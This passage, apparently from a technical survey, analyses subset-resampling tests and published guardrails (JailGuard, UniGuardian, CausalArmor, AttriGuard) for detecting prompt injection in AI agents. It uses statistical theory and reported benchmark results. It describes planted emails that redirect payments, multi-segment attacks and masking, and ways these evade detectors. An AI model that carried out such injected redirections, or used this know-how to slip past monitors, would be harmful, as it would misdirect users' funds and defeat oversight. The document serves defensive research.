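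*On the Uniform Asymptotic Validity of Subsampling and the Bootstrap* (Romano and Shaikh, 2012) gives an example in which subsampling has only the weaker kind of guarantee. An analyst estimates a mean that cannot be negative, and so replaces any negative sample average with zero. If the $n$ observations have a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the scaled error on the full sample is at most $-0.5$ about 31% of the time. On a subset smaller than a quarter of the sample, the cut-off at zero always keeps the scaled error above $-0.5$. The subsets therefore give no sign of these larger errors. More data would not help if the true mean moved closer to zero as $n$ grew. Some one-sided confidence statements remain valid in this example.

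Romano and Shaikh also identify the condition that subsampling needs. The largest difference between the statistic's distributions at sizes $m$ and $n$, over every source in the class, must go to zero. If it doesn't, the guarantee fails at some confidence level. For an agent, the condition would mean that the model behaves much the same on small subsets as on the full context, whatever an attacker writes. The three-part attack in the previous section violates the condition because it works on the full context but almost never on a small subset. A program can use that difference to detect the attack, but the subsampling guarantee doesn't apply when the difference is present.

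### Randomness in the draws

So far the randomness has come from how the households or emails entered the sample. The program adds more randomness by drawing subsets, and the distribution of those draws is known exactly. Theory about the draws therefore needs no assumptions about the context.

Hold the context and the full-context output $y_0$ fixed. Let $A$ be the agreement rate, the probability that a run on a random subset gives the same output as $y_0$. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, $A$ is simply the share of all possible subsets that match. The program estimates it by $\hat A = 1 - D_0$, the share of its $T$ runs that match. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

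$$P\left(|\hat A - A| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2T)}$ at 95% confidence. The margin is about 0.30 with 20 draws and about 0.10 with 200. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the context, so 200 draws give the same margin whether there are 184,756 possible subsets or $10^{29}$.

The inequality holds even if an attacker wrote every segment, as long as the program draws independently and the attacker can't adjust the text after seeing the draws. A later section covers attackers who can.

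The pairwise measure $D$ is less precise. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, but each run belongs to 19 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. In the proof described above, Politis and colleagues use a version of Hoeffding's inequality for averages of this kind. Its bound depends on how many pairs can be formed without reusing a run, which is ten for 20 runs.

| Runs | Margin for agreement with the full context | Margin for $D$ | Lowest $A$ consistent with all runs matching |
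|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.985 |

These margins are wide for the number of runs a program could practically do at every step. If 14 of 20 runs match the full context, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1. Halving a margin takes four times as many runs.

The last column is more encouraging because a tighter bound is available when every run matches. With an agreement rate of $A$, the probability that all $T$ runs match is $A^T$, which is less than 5% for any $A$ below $0.05^{1/T}$. Ten matching runs therefore support the claim that at least 74% of subsets match, while Hoeffding's inequality alone would support only 57%.

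Bootstrapping the outputs would be a mistake here. Romano and Shaikh describe a sample in which every observation is 1. Every bootstrap sample is then identical, so the interval for the true rate contains only the value 1, which falsely implies certainty. If the true rate is 0.995, ten runs will all match about 95% of the time, and each time the interval will exclude the true rate, though only by 0.005.

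More draws give a better estimate of $A$ but do not show what causes its value. In the invoice example, $A$ is 0.5 in the ideal case when one email is planted. It is also 0.5 when the context is clean but only one email gives the genuine account number, so even a near-perfect estimate from a million draws would not distinguish the two cases.

To set a threshold, a developer has to know what values of $A$ clean contexts produce, so the randomness in the data matters again. The same mathematics applies if the independent draws are clean contexts. For example, if a test raises no alarm on 150 of them, its false alarm rate is below 2% with 95% confidence. This holds only if later contexts come from the same source as those 150, so calibrating the test on invoices gives no guarantee for travel bookings.

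### Stability selection

Statisticians have closely studied the inference that outputs are right because they agree. The best-known positive result comes from *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008), which addresses the problem of finding which of many variables affect an outcome. The method runs an existing selection algorithm on about 100 random halves of the data and keeps the variables selected in a large share of the runs.

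"Stability Selection" tested its method on data about 4,088 genes in a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. The test scrambled the values of all but six genes across the 115 samples, so those genes could have no real connection with vitamin production. A standard model-selection method chose 14 scrambled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly, and a version with more randomness picked all six before any scrambled one.

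The method comes with a bound on the expected number $V$ of irrelevant variables that it keeps:

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of variables, $q$ is the average number the algorithm selects per run, and $\pi$ is the share of runs in which a variable has to appear. The bound requires $\pi$ to exceed one half. If the algorithm selects 50 of 1,000 variables on average and the analyst requires 90% of runs, the expected number of irrelevant variables is at most about three.

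The proof assumes that the algorithm does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that swapping their labels would not change their chances of being selected, so none is especially likely to look important. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption is stronger than they would like, but see no way to get equally general error control without something similar. Scrambled genes come close to satisfying it, but a planted claim does not because its author designed it to be more persuasive than an ordinary mistake. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) mentions a trimmed variant for contaminated data, but text designed to look stable is harder to handle than corrupted measurements.

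*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes both assumptions, but its bound limits how many rarely selected variables the method keeps, rather than how many irrelevant ones. Rarely selected variables are those the original algorithm would be unlikely to select on half the data. If each run selects 50 of 1,000 variables and the cut-off is 60%, the method keeps on average at most a quarter as many variables of below-average selection probability as a single run does. The guarantee concerns repeatability, so a false claim repeated in half the segments of a context passes, because almost every subset contains it.

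One part of their method does transfer to the subset test. Shah and Samworth draw subsets in complementary pairs, splitting the data at random into two halves and running the algorithm on each. If a context has one planted segment, every pair has one clean half and one tainted half, whereas two independent draws of half the context include one of each only 50% of the time. In the ideal case, five pairs always give a disagreement of $D = 25/45 \approx 0.56$. The advantage shrinks as the attacker plants more segments. With two planted among 100, a pair includes a clean half about 49% of the time, compared with 43% for two independent draws.

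### Stable clusterings can be wrong

Clustering algorithms sort data points into groups, and the analyst usually has to choose the number of groups, $K$. A popular approach is to run the algorithm on several random subsets for each value of $K$ and choose the value whose groupings differ least. The usual measure of instability is the average distance between pairs of groupings, which has the same form as $D$.

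Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that stability can be unrelated to the right number of groups. The clustering algorithms they studied look for the grouping that minimizes an objective function. With large samples, the result is stable if a single grouping achieves the minimum and unstable if several tie for it. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, illustrates this with three groups of points, two of which lie close together. If the analyst asks for two groups, the algorithm merges the close pair every time, so the answer is stable but wrong. If the three groups are equally far apart, there is no best pair to merge, and the answer changes from sample to sample.

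The proof assumes an idealised algorithm that always finds the lowest cost, and von Luxburg regards the proof's most pessimistic implication as an artefact of that assumption. Real algorithms can get stuck in different places on different runs, which helps to reveal that $K$ is too large. For example, when the data contain two well-separated groups and the analyst asks for three, a common algorithm will split one group about half the time and the other group the rest of the time. A $K$ that is too small is harder to detect, because the resulting clusterings tend to be stable even under the refined theory. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) added that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can link the stability measured on a finite sample to the true stability. *Clustering is Easy When ....What? (2015)* calls the theoretical conclusions about choosing the number of clusters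 by stability "mainly negative".

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off (2020)* quotes the principle behind the approach, that a meaningful clustering must be both good and the only good one. Resampling gives evidence about whether an answer has close rivals, but not about whether it is good. Suppose a user asks an agent to book whichever of two flights has better reviews, and the reviews are evenly balanced. Different subsets will favour different flights, so a clean context produces a lot of disagreement. If an attacker adds five enthusiastic reviews of one flight, that flight may win in nearly every subset, which would reduce the disagreement. A program that treated agreement as a sign of safety would trust the manipulated context more than the clean one.

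### Masking

Many statistical diagnostics remove one observation at a time and measure how much the result changes, a method called leave-one-out. This works well for a single outlier, but several outliers can hide one another, which statisticians call masking.

A small regression shows the effect. Ten observations have $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and two outliers have $x = 10$ and $y = 0$. The least-squares line through the origin has slope $\sum xy / \sum x^2$, which is $10/210$, or about 0.05, for all twelve points. Removing one outlier raises the slope to $10/110$, or about 0.09, and removing both raises it to 1. Someone who removed points one at a time would conclude that no single point mattered much, although the two outliers together account for almost the entire result.

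Planted text can do the same. If two of twenty emails give the false account number, deleting either one leaves the other in place, and the model may give the false number in all twenty leave-one-out runs. Leave-one-out uses subsets of size $n-1$ in the earlier formula, and no such subset is clean once the attacker controls two segments. Random subsets of ten omit both emails 24% of the time, so eight draws include at least one clean subset with probability 0.88. Politis and colleagues cite work showing a similar advantage in statistics, where deleting $d$ observations at a time repairs many of the defects of the classic delete-one method of estimating variance.

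Leave-one-out does better when planted text works only in combination. With the three-part attack, removing any one part restores the normal output, so the program detects all three.

### Guarantees that carry over

Only the guarantees that depend on the program's own random draws still apply. The program can estimate a given context's agreement rate to a known margin of error. For any assumed number of planted segments, it can also calculate the chance that its draws include a clean subset. The theorems about fresh data do not apply, so there is no proven way to set the threshold from a single context. The error bound of stability selection, which would have supported trusting the outputs that recur, does not apply either.

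The surviving results can still support a strong conclusion when combined with the one-sided guarantee from the previous section. Suppose a program draws ten subsets of five segments from a context of 100, and all ten outputs match the full-context output. If an attack has changed the full-context output, and no clean subset can produce the attacker's output, then all ten subsets must have contained planted text. If the attacker controlled 23 segments or fewer, that would happen less than 5% of the time, so the program can rule out such an attack with 95% confidence.

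This conclusion still depends on the assumption about clean subsets, which no resampling theorem guarantees. Only experiments can show how often that assumption holds for a given task and model.

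## Measuring disagreement, and how much clean contexts produce

The examples so far assume that a program can tell whether two outputs agree. Real outputs are sentences, reports and tool calls, and the method used to compare them can determine whether an attacked context scores higher or lower than a clean one. The method also affects the threshold, because clean contexts produce some disagreement under every measure.

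### Comparing words

The simplest measure sets $d$ to 0 if two outputs match character for character and to 1 otherwise. Suppose the genuine account for the invoice ends in 4417 and the attacker's in 9082. In five runs, the model gives the genuine number three times, worded differently each time, and the false number twice in the same words. One of the ten pairs matches, so $D = 0.9$. If the context were clean and the model gave the genuine number in five different sentences, no pair would match and $D$ would be 1, so the clean context would look more suspicious than the attacked one.

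Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks such as scheduling meetings and searching email. Fewer than 5% of the final replies to the same task matched exactly in wording, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order.

In Sharma's experiments on agent memory, differences in wording split the honest votes and let the attacker's answer win, which Sharma calls the consistent minority effect. The planted entry stated a specific falsehood, such as a wrong spending limit, and the model repeated it in nearly the same words whenever a subset included it. Replies from clean subsets varied, and many were different ways of saying that the model did not know. If there are two identical false replies and three differently worded honest ones, a program that counts identical strings gives the false answer two votes and each honest reply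 one, so it returns the false answer.

To fix this, Sharma had a language model label each reply as correct, malicious or neither, and then counted the labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and labeled the replies. In the same example, "neither" wins by three votes to two. Sharma compared the two methods on 15 cases, each with one planted entry among 11. Counting strings returned the attacker's answer in 14 cases (93.3%), while counting labels on the same replies returned it in two (13.3%).

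The effect is real, but those 15 cases probably exaggerate its size. Over 450 trials, the attacker's success rate against the verdict vote was 37.8%, just below the 41.5% upper bound given by Sharma's certificate. Sharma did not repeat the string vote on that scale, but its long-run rate can be roughly estimated. Each run draws five of the 11 entries at random, so it includes the planted one with probability 5/11, and at least two of the five runs include it 75% of the time. If two matching false replies are enough to win, the attacker would beat the string vote about 75% of the time, compared with 38% for the verdict vote, though tied votes could raise the first figure.

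The judge could tell the correct answer from the attacker's because each of Sharma's scenarios came with both. A deployed detector would have neither, but it could still group replies that mean the same thing without knowing which group is right, which is enough to raise an alarm. For example, three replies of "don't know" and two with the same false answer give six differing pairs out of ten, so $D = 0.6$.

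Keyword matching can form such groups with little computation. The program checks each output for phrases on a list, usually ones typical of refusals, and treats two outputs as different if only one contains such a phrase. If three outputs give the genuine account number and two give the false one, none contains a refusal, so $D = 0$ even though the payments would go to two different accounts. Searching for the account numbers themselves would give 0.6, but someone would have to know in advance that the account number matters. It would also fail on a reply that names both numbers to warn against one of them.

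### Comparing meaning

A language-inference model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A program can set $d$ to 1 only for contradictions, so that the measure tolerates rewording and extra detail. *ReliabilityRAG* builds its graph of conflicting documents from contradictions. However, this measure misses omissions. Suppose three of five inbox summaries mention a Friday deadline and two leave it out. No summary contradicts another, so $D = 0$, even though the attacker may have wanted to hide the deadline.

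Clustering by meaning catches the omission. Strict clustering puts two outputs in the same group only if each implies the other, so the five summaries form two groups and $D = 0.6$. But it is hard to decide how fine the groups should be. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about the date of a British law with "1913" before some extra training and "April 1913" afterwards. If three of five runs gave only the year and two also gave the month, strict clustering would again give $D = 0.6$, the same score as a real attack. A looser rule that accepts implication in one direction would give 0, but it would also merge "pay the invoice" with "pay the invoice and forward the bank statement", because the second implies the first.

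A language model acting as judge can apply a more sensible standard than either rule, but it adds some noise of its own. Sharma had two Claude models label 84 replies, and they agreed on 97.6%. Sharma collected no human labels, so both models could have made the same mistakes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, measured the judge's noise separately from the agent's. For the model Kimi 2.6, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points across three complete runs of the agent. The standard deviation was 0.79 points when the same records were judged three times, so the judge was about as variable as the agent.

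### Comparing tool calls

For an agent, the most important output is usually the action. Yagubyan defines two measures for comparing actions between runs. Tool sequence similarity counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into another's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Argument consistency is calculated at each step as the number of argument values two runs share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Yagubyan averages both measures over all pairs of runs.

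Suppose that in each of five runs the assistant looks up the supplier and then makes a payment with three arguments: an account, an amount and a reference. Three runs use the genuine account and two use the attacker's, with everything else the same. The tool sequences are identical, so their similarity is 1. For the payment step, four of the ten pairs of runs match completely and score 1. The other six share two of four distinct values and score 0.5, so the average for that step is 0.7. The lookup step scores 1, so argument consistency, averaged over the two steps, is 0.85.

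In Yagubyan's experiments, which involved no attacks, the average argument consistency was only 0.69. A diverted payment would therefore look more consistent than ordinary clean work. The clean runs varied mostly in search phrases, date formats and message wording, and Yagubyan found no significant link between this variation and task failure. Changes in the tool sequence mattered more. Agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where the sequences were most consistent and 61.2% where they were less consistent.

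Despite that result, ignoring arguments is unsafe because the account number is what an attacker wants to change. It is better to compare only the arguments that determine what the action does, such as the recipient and the amount. In the payment example, this gives $D = 0.6$. The program needs a list of these arguments for each tool, and it will still miss an attack that changes only the text of the reply.

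### JailGuard: embedding distance

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts get similar lists. Comparing embeddings measures how much two texts differ in meaning, instead of giving a yes or no. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its alarm on this measure. It is one of the methods most similar to the subset test, but it makes small edits to a prompt and leaves every segment in place, so its results are indirect evidence about that test.

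The idea behind JailGuard is that attacks are fragile, so small random edits often break them without changing the answer to an ordinary question. The program makes eight altered copies of a prompt by inserting punctuation, inserting a meaningless marker at random points, or translating the text into another language and back. It runs the model on each copy, turns each response into an embedding and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. For response $i$, the similarities to all the responses, scaled to add up to 1, form a distribution $Q_i$. The program then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, for each pair:

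$$D_{ij} = \sum_k Q_i(k)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

The program flags the prompt if any $D_{ij}$ reaches 0.02. It also flags the prompt if all eight responses are refusals, because a broken attack can leave only refusals, which resemble one another.

This measure can miss small but important differences between responses. If four of five responses are identical and the fifth has a similarity of 0.9 to them, the largest divergence is 0.0036, less than a fifth of the threshold. The similarity would have to fall to about 0.78 before the program flagged the prompt. Two sentences that differ only in an account number are likely to be much more similar than that, particularly since JailGuard embeds each response by averaging its word vectors.

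Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard with GPT-3.5, a model from several generations ago, on 6,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 successful attacks, half of them prompt injections and half attempts to make the model produce harmful content. JailGuard caught 86.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the ordinary prompts. These rates may slightly overstate its performance, because they chose the threshold using 70% of the data and then measured performance on all of it. When they searched the same responses for refusal phrases instead of measuring divergence, the share of attacks caught fell to 41.8%.

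A false alarm rate of 13.8% would make an agent hard to use. If the agent processed 1,000 clean contexts a day, false alarms would stop it about 138 times. If one context in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

The false alarms also show what to expect from clean contexts in a subset test. Some came from prompts that invite varied answers, such as a request for group chat names, and no choice of edits helped with those. Others came from differences in wording. Most responses to a question about whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole were nearly identical, but a few made the same point in very different words, and the divergence reached 0.11. Heavier edits caused more false alarms, with synonym replacement producing them on 27.5% of ordinary prompts. Removing half of a context changes it far more than swapping synonyms does, so a subset test could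 well do worse unless the context repeats the important information.

Running the model more often did not solve the problem either. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, going from two altered copies to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66% to 100%. But for most kinds of edit, overall accuracy peaked between six and 14 copies and then declined as false alarms increased. JailGuard's alarm depends on the largest divergence between any two responses, and 32 responses make 496 pairs, any one of which can set it off. Because $D$ is an average, it does not grow with the number of pairs, but it dilutes the effect of a single affected run.

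### UniGuardian: token probabilities

A program with access to the model's internals can also compare the probabilities behind the outputs. Suppose all five runs give the genuine account number, but the model assigns that number probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.97. Comparing the texts gives $D = 0$, but the two low values show that those runs came closer to producing a different answer. The cause might be planted text in those subsets or the absence of an email that confirmed the number. Many companies that host models do not provide these probabilities in enough detail for this test.

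Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, use a version of this measure that never compares finished outputs. The model first answers the full prompt. The program then makes many copies of the prompt, each with a few random words masked, and checks how strongly the model still supports the original answer. A prompt of 100 words gets 200 copies with three or four masked words each. The score for copy $i$ is

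$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\sigma(L_{i,j}) - \sigma(L_{b,j})\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $L_{i,j}$ and $L_{b,j}$ are the model's raw scores for token $j$ given the masked and the original prompt, and $\sigma$ squeezes each raw score into the range from 0 to 1. The program converts the $S_i$ to z-scores, which measure how far each lies from the average in units of the standard deviation, and takes the highest as the suspicion score. To save time, it processes all the copies in one batch while the model is writing its answer.

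If the suspicion score used ordinary z-scores, it would fall as planted text affected more of the copies. When one of five copies stands out and the other four score the same, its z-score is 2 however large the gap is. When three of the five stand out equally, the highest z-score is only 0.82. Lin and colleagues report some suspicion scores above 4,000, which an ordinary z-score over a few hundred copies cannot reach, so their code must standardise in some other way and may avoid this problem.

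Lin and colleagues report results as auROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and five sets of prompts, UniGuardian scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on prompt injection. Asking the model directly whether the prompt was safe did worse in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The false alarm rate depends on the threshold, so it can't be read from these figures. Lin and colleagues excluded failed attacks, so they measured how well UniGuardian recognises influence, which suits the purpose of the subset test.

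UniGuardian scored between 0.94 and nearly 1 on backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model and triggers with a particular word or phrase. Lin and colleagues attribute the better result to that training. The method also assumes that removing any word of the trigger disables the attack. This is plausible for a one-word trigger, but an instruction several sentences long can easily still work after losing three words. Dropping whole segments would avoid that weakness, but it would also remove more of the evidence the model needs to answer correctly.

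### Why clean contexts disagree

Outputs from different subsets of a clean context can differ because the model's sampling is partly random, its answer depends on where a segment appears, a subset lacks the necessary evidence, or honest sources conflict.

**Sampling noise** appears even when the input stays the same. In Yagubyan's experiments the tools always returned the same results, yet tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 over repeated runs. The models ran at temperature 1, a common default for the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Temperature 0 reduces the noise without removing it. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a memory benchmark six times at temperature 0, and the number of correct answers varied by 13 out of 1,540. *STALE* (2026) asked each model small fixed sets of questions five times, and the standard deviation of overall accuracy ranged from 1.7% to 4.7%.

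These totals can hide a lot of disagreement. If 50 answers changed from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, the total would stay the same. Manipulated contexts are noisy too. *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024) shows the same planted instruction failing on one attempt and succeeding on a repeat.

**Sensitivity to position** matters because dropping segments moves the ones that remain. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang and colleagues reordered five retrieved documents, one of which contained the answer. With a small Llama model from 2024, reordering the other four could produce a false answer for 50.8% of 1,000 questions when the useful document was fixed in first place, and for 85.5% when it was fixed in fourth.

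Those figures come from a search for orders that cause errors, whereas a subset test draws its subsets at random. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the documents once, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the training method and the question set. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, also found that order usually had a limited effect. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,891 questions with five to 100 documents in three orders.

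Their measure of robustness to order is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the score across the three orders, and every model averaged above 0.75. If each answer is simply right or wrong, 0.75 means that reordering changed the result in about 27% of cases, so even a score that high could mean many false alarms. The measure also treats two different wrong answers as the same, which hides some disagreement. A program can avoid adding the effects of reordering to those of removal by keeping the remaining segments in their original order.

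**Missing evidence** is probably the largest cause when the context states an important fact only once. The formula for clean subsets in the second section gives the chance that a subset lacks such a fact, where $r$ is now the number of segments that state it. The table assumes 20 emails, subsets of ten, and a model that answers correctly whenever it has the fact and otherwise replies that it cannot tell.

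| Emails that state the fact | Subsets that lack it | Expected $D$ on a clean context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

A program could leave "cannot tell" replies out of the comparison, which would bring every value in the last column to 0. It would then miss attacks meant to stop the model from answering.

The model may also know the answer from its training, in which case removing segments affects its answer less. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) compared answers with and without retrieved documents. Claude Sonnet 4 changed about 15.5% of its answers, o4-mini about 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 14%. These rates are low given that all the documents were removed at once, but agents are often asked about things no model could have learned in training, such as this month's invoice.

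Splitting the context can remove evidence before any sampling. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut Wikipedia passages into pieces and discarded very short leftovers. This removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions when the pieces were 80 tokens long, and to three when they were 140 tokens long.

More evidence can also make answers worse. When Muthyam gave a small model five pieces of evidence instead of three, the prompt contained the answer more often (80% of the time, up from 75%), but exact matches with the correct answer fell from 48% to 37%. The longer prompts were close to that model's length limit, so newer models may not show the same drop. If they do show it, the full context can give a worse answer than a subset, and the two will disagree even though the context is clean.

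**Honest conflict** between sources is the hardest cause of disagreement to separate from an attack. Suppose a supplier changed banks in March, and one old email still gives the previous account number. If the model follows that email whenever a subset includes it, the outputs will split just as they would if an attacker had written it. Sources can also differ without either being wrong. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives an example of a system answering two wordings of one question differently, with both answers factually correct. Rewording a question can change which documents the system retrieves, much as random subsets change which documents the model sees.

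Extra runs can separate some of these causes. Running each subset twice shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. If two runs on the same subset differ 20% of the time and runs on different subsets differ 25% of the time, the choice of segments explains little of the disagreement. Running a subset again in a different order shows the effect of position. If most of the remaining disagreement is between an answer and "cannot tell", missing evidence is the likely reason. Two definite answers that contradict each other suggest a real conflict between segments, and the program then has to check who wrote the segments that support each answer.

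### Setting the threshold

A developer can set $\tau$ by running the test on $N$ contexts known to be clean and taking the $k$-th highest score. The program then raises an alarm when a new context scores above $\tau$. If the new context is clean and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all $N+1$ scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $k/(N+1)$. With 199 clean contexts and $k = 4$, the limit is 2%.

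For example, suppose eight runs on each of 199 clean invoice contexts give $D = 0$ for 180 of them, 0.25 for 14, 0.43 for four and 0.54 for one. The fourth-highest score is 0.43, so the program raises an alarm only above 0.43, which requires at least three runs on each side of a two-way split. In the ideal case of one planted email among 20 and subsets of ten, the program catches the attack 71% of the time. If it could raise an alarm at any disagreement, it would catch the same attack 99% of the time, so disagreement in about one clean context in ten eliminates more than a quarter of the detections.

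If only 20 clean contexts had been tested without an alarm, instead of the 150 in the previous section's example, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) shows that test prompts are often near-duplicates and so carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. The same would be true of 199 invoices built from ten templates. Planted text in the supposedly clean contexts can also raise the threshold and hide later attacks.

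A threshold that works for one task can fail badly on another. In Yagubyan's experiments, argument consistency averaged 0.72 on clearly specified tasks but 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Cao and colleagues found much lower robustness when models wrote long answers to customer-support questions than when they gave short answers or checked a claim. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted overlapping word pairs for the long answers. A threshold set on short factual questions would still probably cause many false alarms on reports and open-ended requests, while one set on reports would miss attacks on payments.

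The threshold also depends on the model and its settings. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to tune JailGuard again for each system. Cao and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen models became noticeably less robust with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum, even on simple questions. A developer who reduces reasoning to make the extra runs cheaper should expect more disagreement on clean contexts and needs to collect the clean scores with the same reasoning setting.

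## Needed information and planted instructions

A threshold can separate attacked contexts from clean ones only if their scores differ. When only one legitimate segment contains the answer, a clean context may score the same as an attacked one, because the output depends on that segment just as it would depend on a single planted one.

### The identification problem

A context of 100 emails might contain a single honest email that gives the account number the user needs, or a single planted email that makes the model give a false number. With ten random subsets of 50 emails, the planted email raises an alarm with probability 0.998 in the ideal case, as calculated earlier. The honest email raises an alarm with the same probability, because it also appears in half of all subsets.

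The number of affected runs has the same distribution in both contexts, so a higher threshold removes true and false alarms at the same rate. More runs don't help, and neither does comparing them with the full-context output, because the agreement rate $A$ is also the same. Statisticians call this an identification problem, in which two explanations imply the same data and can't be distinguished however much is collected.

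An answer that needs two honest segments is available even less often. A subset of 50 contains both with probability

$$\frac{50 \cdot 49}{100 \cdot 99} \approx 0.25.$$

If the model replies "I cannot tell" for the other 75% of subsets, the outputs from ten draws disagree 94% of the time, and $D$ exceeds 0.3 about 75% of the time. An attack that needs two planted segments to work gives the same figures.

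The content of the outputs helps somewhat, since two conflicting numbers are more suspicious than a number and a "cannot tell". But an attacker can also supply the only number in the context, for instance by emailing payment details before the supplier does. The outputs then look just like those from a lookup of genuine details.

### Influence and authorization

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, distinguish what shaped an action (influence) from what the user permitted (authorization). In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's result has to influence the payment because the agent needs the number. But the user chose the recipient, and the tool has no authority to change that choice. If text in a tool result leads the agent to pay Mallory instead,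 the result has again influenced the payment, but the user did not authorize it.

The subset test measures influence. The table applies it to this example, assuming 100 segments, subsets of 50 and a model that asks for the account number when that number is missing. Every run includes the user's request.

| Situation | Outputs across subsets | Expected $D$ | Did the user authorize the full-context payment? |
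|---|---|---|---|
| The request gives Alice's number | Alice every time | 0 | yes |
| One tool result gives Alice's number | Alice 50%, asks 50% | 0.50 | yes |
| The request gives Alice's number; one planted segment redirects the payment | Alice 50%, Mallory 50% | 0.50 | no |
| One tool result gives Alice's number; one planted segment redirects the payment | Mallory 50%, Alice 25%, asks 25% | 0.62 | no |

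Moving Alice's number from the request to a tool result raises the expected disagreement by 0.50, although the user authorized the same payment in both cases. Attacking the lookup that returns the number raises it by only another 0.12.

### Guardrails that test dependence

Three published guardrails also change part of the input to find out what an action depends on. None draws random subsets, so their results are indirect evidence about the subset test, but each has to handle cases where the agent looks up information it needs for the task.

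**CausalArmor** uses leave-one-out. As Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *CausalArmor*, it checks only actions that could do serious harm, such as sending a message or writing a file. When the agent proposes such an action $Y$, the program removes the user's request from the context $C$, and separately removes each outside segment. For each removed part $X$, it calculates how much support the action loses:

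$$\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a model assigns to the text of the action, and $|Y|$ is the length of that text in tokens. A smaller model does the scoring, because many providers of large models do not supply these probabilities. By default, the program treats a segment as suspicious if its $\Delta$ exceeds that of the user's request.

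When a segment looks suspicious, the agent continues, but another model first rewrites the segment to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. The program also blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, since the agent may already have accepted the planted instruction. The agent then chooses its action again. Without the blanking step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

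On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, CausalArmor cut the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack from 32.5% to 0.6%. Tasks without attacks took 1.3 times as long as with no defence. In a harder test, another model acted as the attacker, reading the conversation and rewriting a shop's product catalogue accordingly. CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion without attacks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

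The method is likely to flag legitimate lookups as suspicious, because a model that has not been shown Alice's account number can hardly assign it a high probability. The rewriting step should limit the harm by leaving a plain account number unchanged.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) weakens outside text without removing it. A model rewrites each tool result, turning structured data into plain sentences and commands into statements about what the text says. The program then reruns the agent on the rewritten results, with its earlier actions unchanged. A proposed tool call goes ahead if the second run produces the same call. If the second run uses the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the call fits the user's task. The program blocks any call that fails these checks. Rewriting should preserve Alice's account number, so a legitimate lookup has a good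 chance of passing.

He and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed types of attack, and none of the attacks succeeded. Without the defence, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 16.9% of the time on average. When there were no attacks, the defence raised task completion from 58% to 67% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered it from 60% to 54% on Llama 3.3 70B. Runs took about three times as long with the defence.

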